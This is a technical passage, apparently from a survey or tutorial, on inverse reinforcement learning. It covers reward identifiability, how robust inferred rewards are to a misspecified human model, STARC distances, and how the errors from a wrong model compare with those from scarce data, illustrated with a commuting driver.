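A better reply is to collect different data. If we also watch the driver during a month when the motorway is jammed half the time, we learn that the motorway's average reward that month is −20. Together with the earlier average of −14, this gives two equations in two unknowns, and the only solution is −10 for a clear road and −30 for a jam.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for maximum causal entropy, with rewards that depend on the state and the action. In one environment, every reward that fits has the form

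R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

where π is the observed policy, α is the weight of the bonus for randomness, and V is an unknown number for each state. Any choice of V works. A second environment gives another equation for the same reward, with its own unknown V. Setting the two equal produces one equation for each combination of state and action. With 20 states and 5 actions, that makes 100 equations for 40 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, in a sense that the theorem makes precise, the only freedom left is to add a constant to the reward at every step, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. The environments can differ in their transition function or their discount factor.

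*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two environments to be enough to identify the reward, and a separate condition for when only the discount factors differ. Optimal demonstrators reveal less about the reward, but Cao and colleagues cite a 2017 result that, if the reward depends only on the state, demonstrations from suitably chosen environments determine it up to scale and a constant.

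If the reward can also depend on the next state, two environments may not be enough. For example, a road with three possible conditions would need three environments, each with a different mixture of those conditions, to separate the rewards. The ambiguity from potential shaping would remain however many times the transition function changed, though it would be harmless unless the discount factor changed.

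The environments also have to differ enough. Similar environments remove the ambiguity in principle, but with finite data they can leave a large error in the inferred reward. If jams had risen only from 20% to 21%, the two averages would be −14 and −14.2, and the learner would have to infer how much worse a jam is than a clear road from a gap of 0.2. An error of 0.1 in one average would make a jam look 10 or 30 units worse, instead of the true 20.

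It is therefore important to choose the environments well, and Villin and colleagues (2026) study how to do this. Their learner first observes the expert in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would be most informative about the most uncertain parts of the reward. After the first phase, the loss from having few demonstrations (the C/N term in their bound) does not depend on how many environments are available, so adding redundant ones does little harm.

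In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes. A version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The version that skipped the first phase often picked mazes whose goals were walled off. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same to them.

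How well the reward transfers still depends on which environments are available. With ten environments that all differed considerably, choosing actively cut the worst loss to 0.03, and taking turns did about as well. With the uneven collection, where some environments were near-duplicates and others were isolated, the worst loss was 0.13 for active choice, 0.20 for taking turns and 0.24 for staying in one environment. These were small simulated environments, and the reward was a weighted sum of known features. Better data can resolve the ambiguity, but someone has to be able to put the person in sufficiently different situations.

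Choosing environments well does not make up for a wrong human model. The misspecification term ε in the bound by Villin and colleagues stays the same whichever environments the learner chooses.

More environments can make a wrong model look more convincing, because they can leave only one reward that fits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studied experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors tested had exactly one reward, up to a constant, that reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. A learner that assumed the wrong discount factors would still have found a unique reward that fit perfectly. With the full set of experts in each problem, the mistake was detectable because only the true discount factors allowed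 any reward to fit.

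## Which mistakes in the human model leave the inferred reward usable?

A learner with the wrong discount factor can find a reward that fits the human's behaviour perfectly but is still wrong. Other mistakes do less damage. If a driver is more careless than the learner assumes, the learner may misjudge how strongly the driver prefers one route to another but still correctly infer which one they prefer. No human model is exactly right, so anyone using an inferred reward needs to know which mistakes are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify these mistakes for the three standard human models. Their 2024 paper extends the results and is the source of the theorem numbers below.

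### A definition of robustness

As before, the process g turns a person's true reward into behaviour, and f is the learner's human model. We also need a standard by which two rewards count as equivalent, written R₁ ≡ R₂. The model f is then *robust to misspecification with g* if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ ≡ R₂.
2. For every behaviour that g can produce, there is a reward for which f predicts it.
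3. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ ≡ R₂.
4. f ≠ g.

Condition 1, the main idea, requires every reward R₁ that the learner might infer from watching the person to be equivalent to the person's true reward R₂. Condition 2 is the earlier requirement that the learner's model can explain whatever the person does. Condition 4 only requires that the model contain a mistake.

Condition 3 requires the learner to succeed when its model is correct. This excludes learners that succeed with a wrong model only by luck. Suppose a model predicts that people who love motorways take the motorway, people who hate them take the side streets, and people with a mild feeling either way take the ring road. The learner then can't tell whether someone on the ring road mildly likes or mildly dislikes motorways. If in reality everyone who likes motorways takes the motorway and everyone who dislikes them takes the side streets,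 the learner never makes a serious error, but only because nobody takes the ring road.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Two rewards are equivalent under the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and under the stronger one if they have the same policy ordering. Both apply to a single environment and discount factor.

If a model satisfies condition 3, Lemma 15 gives a simple test for the remaining conditions. A mistake is harmless exactly when, for every reward, a person with that reward behaves as the model predicts for some equivalent reward. We can therefore find all the harmless mistakes by taking every change to a reward that preserves equivalence, such as the shaping and rescaling in the previous section, and working out what the model predicts after the change. The table gives the results.

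| Learner's human model | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies | Mistakes that preserve the policy ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person's most likely actions are always the best ones | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Those where the person acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies | A wrong weight on randomness |
| Perfect optimality | None | None |

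### A wrong beta

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 2 takes the motorway on 50% of mornings, the ring road on 30% and the side streets on 20%. The motorway is then better than the ring road by ½ log(0.5/0.3), or 0.26 minutes, and the ring road is better than the side streets by 0.20 minutes. A learner that assumes β = 1 leaves out the factor of ½ and infers gaps of 0.51 and 0.41 minutes. These gaps are twice the true ones, but the routes are still ranked in the right order.

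The policy ordering also ranks policies that mix the routes. A driver who tosses a coin each morning to choose between the motorway and the side streets loses an average of 0.23 minutes compared with always taking the motorway, slightly less than the 0.26 lost by always taking the ring road. Doubling every gap preserves this comparison too.

By Theorem 57, a wrong β is the only mistake in a Boltzmann learner's human model that always preserves the policy ordering. The true β may depend on what the person wants, so it does no harm if people with more at stake are more careful. But β has to be the same in every state. Suppose a driver is alert in the morning, with β = 2, and tired in the evening, with β = 0.5. The slower of two routes takes 1 minute longer in the morning and 2 minutes longer in the evening. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers differences of 2 minutes in the morning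 and 1 minute in the evening, so it wrongly ranks taking the slower route as worse in the morning.

A wrong β is harmless only if the learner can rescale the whole reward. Villin and colleagues, whose learner considers rewards up to a maximum size, add that the rescaled reward must fall within that limit. In the commute example with an unknown dislike of motorways, the learner couldn't rescale the whole reward because the value of a minute was already fixed. It could only compensate for a different β by changing *w*, so it inferred a dislike worth three minutes with one β and four with another. These two values can lead an assistant to choose different routes once the roads change.

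### When the most common choice is the best one

If we only need the optimal policies, a Boltzmann learner can tolerate many more mistakes. By Theorem 56, it recovers them whenever the person has a nonzero chance of taking every action and their most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. If two actions tie for best, the person must take them equally often. Skalse and Abate expect the first requirement to matter little in practice, since most sensible algorithms would treat an action the person never takes as one they take very rarely.

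A driver takes the best of three routes on 80% of mornings and otherwise picks at random between the other two. The driver isn't Boltzmann-rational, because they are as likely to take a terrible route as a slightly slower one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best route, but it infers that the other two are equally good, even if one takes an hour longer. An assistant using the inferred reward might therefore choose badly when it can't take the best route.

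The result fails when a bias makes a worse action the most likely one. For example, the driver with β = 2 might overestimate the motorway's journey time by 0.5 minutes. They would then take the motorway on 27% of mornings, the ring road on 44% and the side streets on 29%, so the learner would conclude that the ring road is best. Correcting the learner's β would not help, because a Boltzmann learner ranks the routes by how often the driver takes them, whatever value of β it uses.

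If the driver overestimates the time by only 0.2 minutes, the motorway remains the most common choice, at 40%, and the learner correctly identifies the best route. But the learner underestimates the motorway's advantage over the ring road, so it wrongly prefers the ring road to the coin toss. Even this smaller bias would change the most common choice of a different driver whose two best routes were only 0.1 minutes apart. Robustness has to hold for every reward a person might have, so a fixed bias of this kind rules it out, however small the bias.

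Theorem 56 is a limited result. In the environment where the person was observed, the optimal policy for the inferred reward is always to do whatever the person does most often in each state. A program could find the same policy by counting the person's actions, without inferring a reward. That policy can be much better than the person's own behaviour, since it leaves out their slips. But the theorem doesn't support using the reward in a new environment, which was the main reason for inferring one.

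### Causal entropy and perfect optimality

The causal-entropy model resembles the Boltzmann model under the stronger standard. Its predictions depend only on the size of the reward relative to the weight on randomness, so a mistake in the weight rescales the inferred reward, which preserves the ordering of policies. No other mistake preserves that ordering in general (Theorem 59). Under the weaker standard, Skalse and Abate give only the general test, because they found no intuitive way to describe the people who pass it.

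The two noisy models are not interchangeable. Suppose one road leads to a junction where one of the five exits earns 1 and the other four lose 10, and another road leads to a junction where all five exits earn 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first road is worth 0.9 and the second 0.45. But a person who follows the causal-entropy model with a weight of 1 takes the second road about 73% of the time, because they get a bonus for choosing at random among its exits. A Boltzmann learner watching this person would wrongly conclude that the second road is better.

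The optimality model is not robust to anything (Theorem 58). It generally fails the stronger standard even when it is correct (see the previous section). It meets the weaker standard only if the person takes all of the optimal actions and no others. If a driver whose best route is the motorway sometimes takes the ring road, the learner must infer a reward that makes both routes optimal. An assistant using that reward may take the ring road every day.

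These differences arise because a model can be robust to mistakes only if behaviour reveals more than the standard requires (Lemma 14). Under the optimality model, behaviour reveals only which actions are optimal, so any change in the set of actions a person takes changes the answer. Under the Boltzmann model, behaviour also reveals the sizes of the gaps between actions, which an assistant doesn't need if it only has to choose the best one. In the earlier environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy ordering depends on 79 of the 80 quantities that behaviour determines. The other is the overall scale, which is the quantity a mistake in β affects.

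A more sophisticated noisy model is unlikely to avoid this dependence on scale. Suppose a model is continuous, meaning that small enough changes to the reward make only small changes to the predicted behaviour, and that multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves the prediction unchanged. We can then shrink any reward towards zero without changing the prediction, so by continuity the prediction must match the one for zero reward. The model therefore predicts the same behaviour for every reward, and a learner using it can infer nothing about the reward from behaviour (Proposition 61).

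### Short-sightedness and false beliefs

To predict what a person will do, a human model needs a discount factor, which should describe how the person weighs the future, and a transition function, which should describe what they believe their actions will lead to. A short-sighted person may have a lower discount factor than the learner assumes, like the impatient person whose later reward the learner estimated at 0.69 instead of 4. The transition functions can differ because either the person or the learner is wrong about what actions lead to.

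A mistake about the transition function is never harmless in the sense of the definition, even by the weaker standard (Theorem 62). The same is true of a mistake about the discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next (Theorem 63). Both theorems apply to all three standard models.

In the simplified commute, the motorway is worth −10 when clear and −30 when jammed, an average of −14, and the side streets are worth −16. A driver who believes that jams occur on half of all mornings, instead of 20%, expects the motorway to average −20 and, with β = 1, takes it only about 2% of the time. A learner that assumes the driver's beliefs are accurate infers that the motorway is worth −20 on average. Its assistant therefore takes the side streets and loses 2 minutes a day on average.

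Even if the learner's model were corrected to show that the driver expected jams half the time, the learner could infer only that the two motorway rewards average −20. The rewards could be −10 for a clear road and −30 for a jam, or the other way round. At the real rate of jams, the motorway is worth −14 in the first case and −26 in the second.

The proof of Theorem 62 generalises this problem. As the previous section explained, rewards that predict the same behaviour under one transition function need not have the same optimal policies under another. Condition 3 therefore requires the assistant's environment to match the transition function in the learner's model. The environment must also match the person's beliefs, because otherwise two people who need different things from the assistant could behave identically, and the learner would have to give the same answer for both. If the learner's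 model and the person's beliefs differ, the environment can't match both. Theorem 63 follows from the same argument, with discount factors in place of transition functions.

Skalse and Abate find the result for discount factors surprising, because researchers tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and often can't determine afterwards which one the person used. More realistic human models are likely to have the same weakness. Any model that computes behaviour from the standard action values, Q\*, is also sensitive to a wrong transition function (Corollary 64), however elaborate the rest of the model is.

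The restrictions on rewards from the previous section help only a little here. Allowing only one transition to carry reward can make a wrong discount factor harmless, but only because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Limiting rewards to states and actions avoids Theorem 62, but a Boltzmann learner would still keep the policy ordering only if the person's false beliefs changed their behaviour exactly as a different β would. It is hard to think of a real false belief that does this, since such beliefs usually make some actions look better and others worse.

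The standard models also leave out two well-documented human tendencies. People often discount hyperbolically, so they are most impatient about short delays, and they tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. A driver who dislikes risk may usually take the side streets even though the motorway is faster on average. A Boltzmann learner will get the best route wrong unless we count that caution as part of what the driver wants.

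### What the theorems leave out

The theorems assume a learner that commits to one discount factor and one transition function, so they don't cover a learner that estimates these along with the reward. They also assume that the person follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. Someone who is still learning the roads, or who resolves each evening to leave early and changes their mind each morning, has no such policy.

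The definition also requires a guarantee, and a learner without one may still do well most of the time. As with ambiguity, a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit does not change whether a model meets the definition (Theorem 79). Knowledge about the person can make a difference if the learner uses it. Suppose 95% of people have rewards in some limited set, perhaps because few outcomes matter to them, and the learner picks a reward from this set whenever one fits. If its model is robust for rewards in the set, it will infer a reward equivalent to the person's own at least 95% of the time. Skalse and Abate describe their work on this case as preliminary.

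Finally, equivalence is binary, so a reward that swaps the order of two almost equally good policies fails the stronger standard, as does one that reverses the entire ranking.

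## Do small mistakes in the human model cause only small errors in the reward?

If a nearly right human model gives a nearly right reward, each advance in psychology should make inferred rewards more trustworthy. Otherwise, reward learning may never be reliable enough for uses where errors have serious consequences. Hong and colleagues (2022) concluded that better human models generally give better rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that very mild mistakes in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. The two teams measure the error in a reward differently and make different assumptions about ambiguity.

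### A nearly correct model and a badly wrong reward

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by a list of parameters, θ, which might include how much a driver dislikes motorways. They measure the error in an inferred reward by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choice probabilities and those the model predicts for someone with the same reward.

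Their Theorem 2 is bad news. Take any human model and any set of demonstrations in which the person chooses from a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel. There is always a possible person whose choice probabilities are as close to the model's as we like, in every state and for every reward, but whose inferred parameters are wrong by at least half the width of the allowed range. (The theorem gives a larger figure, which is impossible if the estimate falls in the middle of the range.)

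For example, suppose a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they like low or high settings. The learner sees a single setting, 0.99, and infers that they like high ones. They actually like low ones, but they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a tiny interval around 0.99. If the interval is narrow enough, they still almost never choose a setting inside it, so the model of their behaviour is almost exactly right.

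Hong and colleagues regard such cases as contrived, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the observations are made. More observations would also reveal the error, since nearly all of this person's settings would be low. Theorem 2 is therefore about unrepresentative samples and doesn't show that the reward learned in the limit of unlimited data is wrong.

### A bound on the error

Theorem 3 is the good news. Under two assumptions, the expected squared error in the parameters satisfies

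E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ\* is the true parameter list and θ̃ is the inferred one. D is the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction for θ\*, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the parameters change.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with unlimited data. The learner settles on θ̃ because the average log-likelihood peaks there. If the curve bends downwards with curvature of at least c, then at θ\* it is at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² below the peak. But no parameters can predict the person's choices better than the true probabilities do, and at θ\* the model falls short of those by exactly D. The drop from the peak is therefore at most D, which gives the bound. (The published proof is longer, and one step treats choices made under the true reward as if the person had made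 them under the inferred one. The shorter argument avoids that step.)

In the now-or-later example, the person's discount factor is 0.5, the immediate reward is 1, and the later reward, x, is 4. A learner knows the immediate reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.51. At x = 4, its model predicts that the person will choose "later" 38.5% of the time, while the true rate is 37.8%, so D is about 0.00011. If x can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, c is about 0.0035. The bound then allows an error of up to 0.25 in x. The learner infers 3.77, an error of 0.23.

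The theorem shows only that refining a human model lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues conclude from this that refinement will steadily improve the inferred reward, but a particular refinement could still make it worse. Halving the divergence lowers the limit by only about 30%.

To apply the theorem to a real bias, we need to know how much divergence the bias causes. For a wrong discount factor, Corollary 5 gives

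D ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and γ̃ and γ\* are the learner's and the person's discount factors. With 5 actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the corollary allows a divergence of 800. But if the learner's model uses 0.99, the divergence can't exceed about 202 whatever the person does, because the model never gives any action a low enough probability. The corollary therefore tells us nothing in this case. To bring its limit down to 1, the two discount factors would have to agree to within about 0.00001.

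Corollary 4, the corresponding result for false beliefs, is just as loose. With the same 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.99, it allows a divergence of 2,000 from misjudging the chance of one outcome by one percentage point. The looseness comes from the corollaries, not from Theorem 3, which was nearly exact in the now-or-later example.

### What the bound assumes

The first assumption, which Hong and colleagues themselves call "rather strong", is that only one reward fits the data best. The second is *strong log-concavity*, which requires the curvature to be at least some positive constant c for every action, every state and every direction in which the parameters can change.

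Strong log-concavity rules out ambiguity even without the first assumption. Suppose two different rewards predicted the same choice probabilities. Since the log-probability of every action curves downwards between the two rewards, the reward halfway between them would give every action a higher probability than they do. The probabilities would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

Taken literally, the condition also requires the person's choices in each state alone to identify the whole reward, so with five actions the reward can have at most four unknown parameters. The proof needs the curvature only on average over the states the person visits, which removes that limit. But the average curvature is still zero along any change to the reward that leaves behaviour unchanged.

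The condition can also fail when the reward is unique. Hong and colleagues interpret it roughly to mean that if raising a reward has made an action less popular, raising it further can't make the action popular again. They give a counterexample in a grid of nine squares, where going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. This happens because the value of an action is the value of the best plan that starts with it, and two different plans can start by going up, one attractive at low θ and the other at high θ.

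Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it usually holds. The objection is fair, though Hong and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They suspect a weaker condition would be enough, and warn that relying on the bound where its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

### The tests

In 2022, Hong and colleagues also tested whether small divergences come with small reward errors in practice. Their first tests used three grid worlds of 8 by 4 squares. A simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or try to reach a goal worth 3, at the risk of getting stuck in lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal, which it had to choose from 64 values between 1 and 4.

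Some simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong move, so they headed for the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and stopped too readily at the waypoint. The researchers calculated the behaviour exactly instead of sampling it, so limited data did not affect the results. As either bias grew, so did both the divergence and the reward error, and small divergences went with small errors.

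The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown part of the reward was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated players either misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the game. The learner received 10,000 observations at a time, and the results were similar.

For a test with real people, the researchers collected games from 10 players and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The imitation program then served as the "person", and the learner's human model mixed this program with a near-optimal player. As the imitation program's share of the mixture rose, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell.

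This is encouraging, but the test made improvement easy. The researchers already had the correct model, since the imitation program served as the person, and they moved the learner's model straight towards it. A psychologist improving a model of real drivers doesn't have the correct model to aim for, and may fix one bias while leaving another that the first had partly cancelled out.

In every test, the learner also estimated only a single number. The grid-world learner could raise or lower the value of the goal, but it couldn't move reward between squares as potential shaping does. The tests therefore show what happens when the researcher already knows nearly all of the reward.

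### A distance based on regret

Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling a reward can change its parameters a lot without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative have almost the same parameters but rank all policies in opposite orders. Their alternative, the STARC distance, removes the differences that don't affect the ranking and then compares what is left.

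Suppose a driver chooses among the motorway, the ring road and the side streets every morning, with true rewards of −10, −12 and −14. A learner infers −10, −12 and −11. The calculation has three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from the original only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution, take the one with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In this example, that means subtracting the average, which leaves (2, 0, −2) for the true reward and (1, −1, 0) for the inferred one.
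2. Divide each result by its length, so that scale no longer matters. This gives about (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0).
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two, which is 0.5.

A STARC distance of 1 means that the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Switching to a policy that scores higher under the learned reward can lose at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the learned and true rewards, where the loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies under the true reward. The largest such loss is also at least another fixed multiple of the distance. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

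In the example, the learner wrongly ranks the side streets above the ring road. Taking the side streets instead of the ring road would lower the driver's reward by 2, half the gap between the best and worst routes. But the learner still ranks the motorway first, so an assistant that always takes the motorway loses no reward. A distance of 0.5 is therefore serious but not always disastrous.

Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning nearly at right angles after step 1. By their formula, however, orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two rewards picked at random in a large environment are usually close to orthogonal, so an inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one is only a little better than a random guess.

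Hong and colleagues used parameters because some new environments can turn a slight disagreement between two rewards into a large loss, and they could not bound that loss without knowing the environment in advance. STARC has the same problem, because each STARC distance applies to one transition function and one discount factor.

### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate use this distance to ask whether a learner can tolerate every small departure from its human model. Suppose each person's choice probabilities are within δ of the model's prediction. By Theorem 71 of their longer paper, the error in the inferred reward is guaranteed to stay within ε if and only if the model predicts behaviour more than δ apart for any two rewards more than ε apart. Otherwise, a small change in one person's behaviour could make them look like someone with very different wishes.

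No continuous human model passes this test for any ε below 1, however small δ is (Theorem 72). If a person values two options at 0.01 and −0.01, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that they will choose the first option 50.5% of the time. Someone with the opposite rewards would choose it 49.5% of the time. The two rewards are at the maximum distance, 1, but a one-percentage-point shift in behaviour is enough for the learner to confuse them. With smaller rewards, the gap in behaviour would be even smaller.

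Sampling noise can cause the same confusion, because a learner never sees the exact choice probabilities. In about 42% of samples of 100 choices, the person above picks their less preferred option more than half the time. This falls to about 16% with 10,000 choices and 5% with around 27,000. More data eventually reveal any one person's preference, but no fixed number of choices is enough for everybody, because someone else's preference could be weaker.

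Skalse and Abate concede that this proof relies on rewards close to zero, which both people and learning algorithms may rarely have. However, Theorem 84 shows that considering only rewards above a certain length doesn't help. For example, adding 5 to the reward for each option gives (5.01, 4.99) and (4.99, 5.01), which are both long but produce the same choice probabilities as before.

A better restriction limits the length of the reward *after* step 1 of the STARC calculation. If that length has both a minimum and a maximum, a Boltzmann learner can tolerate small enough changes in behaviour. For any ε above zero, two rewards at least ε apart then always lead to behaviour that differs by at least some fixed amount.

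The maximum matters because it is also hard to infer very consistent people's preferences from their choices. With β = 1, someone who values three routes at 20, 10 and 0 takes the second one about once in 22,000 mornings. Swapping the values of the last two routes would barely change the person's behaviour, but the STARC distance between the two reward functions would be 0.5.

It is less clear that real people stay above the minimum. Behaviour under the Boltzmann model depends only on β times the reward, so rewards of 10 and −10 with β = 0.001 give the same 50.5% chance of choosing the better option as rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 with β = 1. A weak pattern in someone's choices can mean they hardly care, or they care a great deal but choose carelessly. In the second case, reversing the preference would do real harm.

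### Small mistakes about discounting and beliefs

The results for wrong discount factors and transition functions rely on a lemma about ambiguity in how people really behave (Lemma 17), not on tiny rewards. Suppose two people have rewards a distance of 1 apart but behave identically. A learner that sees this behaviour has to give the same answer for both, and no answer can be closer than 0.5 to both rewards. In general, if a learner guarantees an error of at most ε, any two people who behave identically must have rewards within 2ε of each other. This limit applies whatever human model the learner uses, so a wrong model can't make up for ambiguity in how people really behave.

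The rest of the argument is the same as in the previous section. If the person's and the learner's discount factors differ, the assistant's discount factor must differ from at least one of them. Whichever it differs from, rewards that predict the same behaviour can be 1 apart for the assistant, so the learner can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

This is Theorem 74, and it holds however close the two discount factors are, as long as actions affect what happens next. Theorem 73 gives the same result for transition functions, even if they differ in only one state. Both apply to all three standard human models. Small mistakes about discounting are hard to avoid because, as Skalse and Abate note, studies of how people discount the future produce a wide range of estimates.

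### Why the two answers differ

These results seem to contradict Theorem 3, under which a small mistake in the discount factor causes only a small error. The now-or-later example, in which the person prefers "now" by 0.5, shows how the results and the theorem can both be true. The table compares a learner that knows the immediate reward with one that has to infer both rewards.

| Learner's discount factor | Inferred later reward if the immediate reward is known | A pair that also fits if both rewards are unknown |
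|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.69 | (−0.96, −2) |
| 0.51 | 3.77 | (−12.77, −100) |
| 0.501 | 3.98 | (−125.25, −1,000) |

In the middle column, the estimate approaches the true value of 4 as the discount factor improves. Every pair in the last column fits the person's choices but reverses their preference. At a discount factor of 0.5, for example, a later reward of −100 is worth −12.5, which is better than an immediate reward of −12.77. Some pair of rewards causes this reversal however small the mistake is, although smaller mistakes require more extreme rewards.

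For the learner with two unknowns, the log-likelihood is flat along the line of pairs that fit, so c is zero and Theorem 3 gives no limit on the error. Hong and colleagues assume there are no such flat directions, but the error in the proof of Theorem 74 grows along them. Theorem 73 similarly relies on next-state redistribution, which Hong and colleagues rule out because their rewards depend only on the state and the action.

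The assumption about ambiguity explains why one team finds a limit on the damage from a wrong discount factor and the other doesn't. A smaller disagreement remains even when only one reward fits. Suppose the person's later reward is 8.1, so they prefer "later" by 0.0125. A learner that knows the immediate reward and assumes a discount factor of 0.51 infers 7.63, which reverses the preference. By the STARC distance this is the largest possible error, because the example contains only one decision. By the distance between parameters it is modest, and the person loses only 0.0125 if the learner acts on it.

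Parameter distance can also make an error look larger than it is. In the earlier example of the person with rewards (1, 4), a learner that uses a discount factor of 0.51 and picks the smallest pair of rewards that fits would infer about (0.49, −0.07). This pair is 4.1 away from the true one, but at the person's own discount factor it makes "now" better by about 0.5, as the true rewards do.

That example also supports the objection that Skalse and Abate's worst cases may be rare, since a learner with a sensible preference for small rewards avoids the reversal. Skalse and Abate accept that their definition is based on the worst case, and that it may be more useful to ask how often the error is large when some rewards are more likely than others. The theorems don't cover this question. The preference for small rewards also doesn't help with every use. An assistant that plans with a discount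 factor of 0.9 should pick "later" for this person, but with the inferred pair it picks "now".

Real data often fall between the two cases, because they distinguish some rewards only weakly. The constant c is then above zero but tiny, and a small mistake in the human model can still cause a large error in the inferred reward. In the earlier example of a driver observed in two months with almost equally frequent jams, an error of 0.1 in one month's average reward shifted the inferred penalty for a jam by 10 units. The 0.1 could come from having too few observations, or from a human model that leaves out how tired the driver was in the second month. Observing more mornings would remove only the first kind of error. If jams occurred on half the mornings in the second month, the same 0.1 would shift the inferred penalty by only about 0.3 units, whatever its source.

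## In experiments, does a wrong human model cost more than scarce data?

Experiments can separate the effect of scarce data from the effect of a wrong human model, because researchers can add data and correct the model independently. So far, which one does more harm depends on how wrong the model is. In simulations with strong biases, a wrong human model can make a learner do worse than if it had seen no behaviour. In two studies that varied the amount of data from real people, a less accurate model mostly meant that the learner needed more data, and the worst failure came from ambiguity.

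### What a fair comparison needs

To compare the two errors, a researcher has to know the true reward and check the inferred reward against it. Both errors must be on the same scale, such as the distance between the inferred and true rewards or the value lost by acting on the inferred one. The researcher also has to vary the amount of data and the accuracy of the model separately. Hong and colleagues used exact choice probabilities in their grid-world tests, so they measured the effect of a wrong model but not the effect of scarce data.

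Most researchers simulate people because their experiments need a known reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered, that a researcher can't assign a particular bias to someone, and that nobody can observe a person's true reward. Asking people what they want doesn't solve this last problem, because the researcher needs a human model to interpret the answers. If that model is wrong, the researcher will evaluate the learner against the wrong reward.

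A programmer can set a simulated person's reward and bias exactly, but can only use biases that someone has already turned into a formula. Real people also behave less regularly than simulated ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had 8 people rate the movements of simulated robots, and reports that they often gave different ratings to movements with similar scores, which a simulated rater would not do. The rewards learned from their ratings still worked almost as well as those learned from simulated ratings.

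Researchers can also give real people a reward, for example by paying them for points in a game. The researchers then know the true reward if the players understand the rules and care about the points, but they still can't choose the players' biases.

### Where the two errors cross

In the now-or-later example, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.5 converges to x = 0.69 for the later reward, whose true value is 4. More data does not remove this error of 3.31. A learner with the right discount factor has a standard error of about 16.5/√n after n choices, which equals 3.31 when n = (16.5/3.31)², or about 25.

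The table adds the wrong model's sampling error, which is small. It also shows how often each learner leads an assistant with a discount factor of 0.9 to pick "now" by mistake.

| Choices observed | Typical error in x, right model | Typical error in x, wrong model | Wrong decisions, right model | Wrong decisions, wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 28% | 78% |
| 25 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 21% | 90% |
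| 100 | 1.65 | 3.3 | 7% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 3.3 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

With fewer than about 25 choices, the wrong model gives a smaller error in x than the right model because its estimates vary less. But it leads to worse decisions at every sample size in the table. The learner with the right model is misled only when "later" makes up less than about 30% of the choices, while the learner with the wrong model is misled whenever it makes up less than half, so any sample that misleads the first also misleads the second.

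The crossover also depends on how wrong the model is. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.51 settles on 3.77, an error of only 0.23. With the right model, the standard error takes about 5,100 choices to fall to that level. Halving the error caused by the wrong model quadruples the number of choices needed, because the standard error varies inversely with the square root of the sample size.

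IRL in larger problems has the same slow rate. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that on the hardest problems the number of samples a learner needs is at least of the order of

H³SA (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in the task. The learner's error must be at most ε, except with probability δ. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as much data, and doubling the length of the task takes about eight times as much. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes this as the first lower bound of its kind for a learner that can choose which states to sample.

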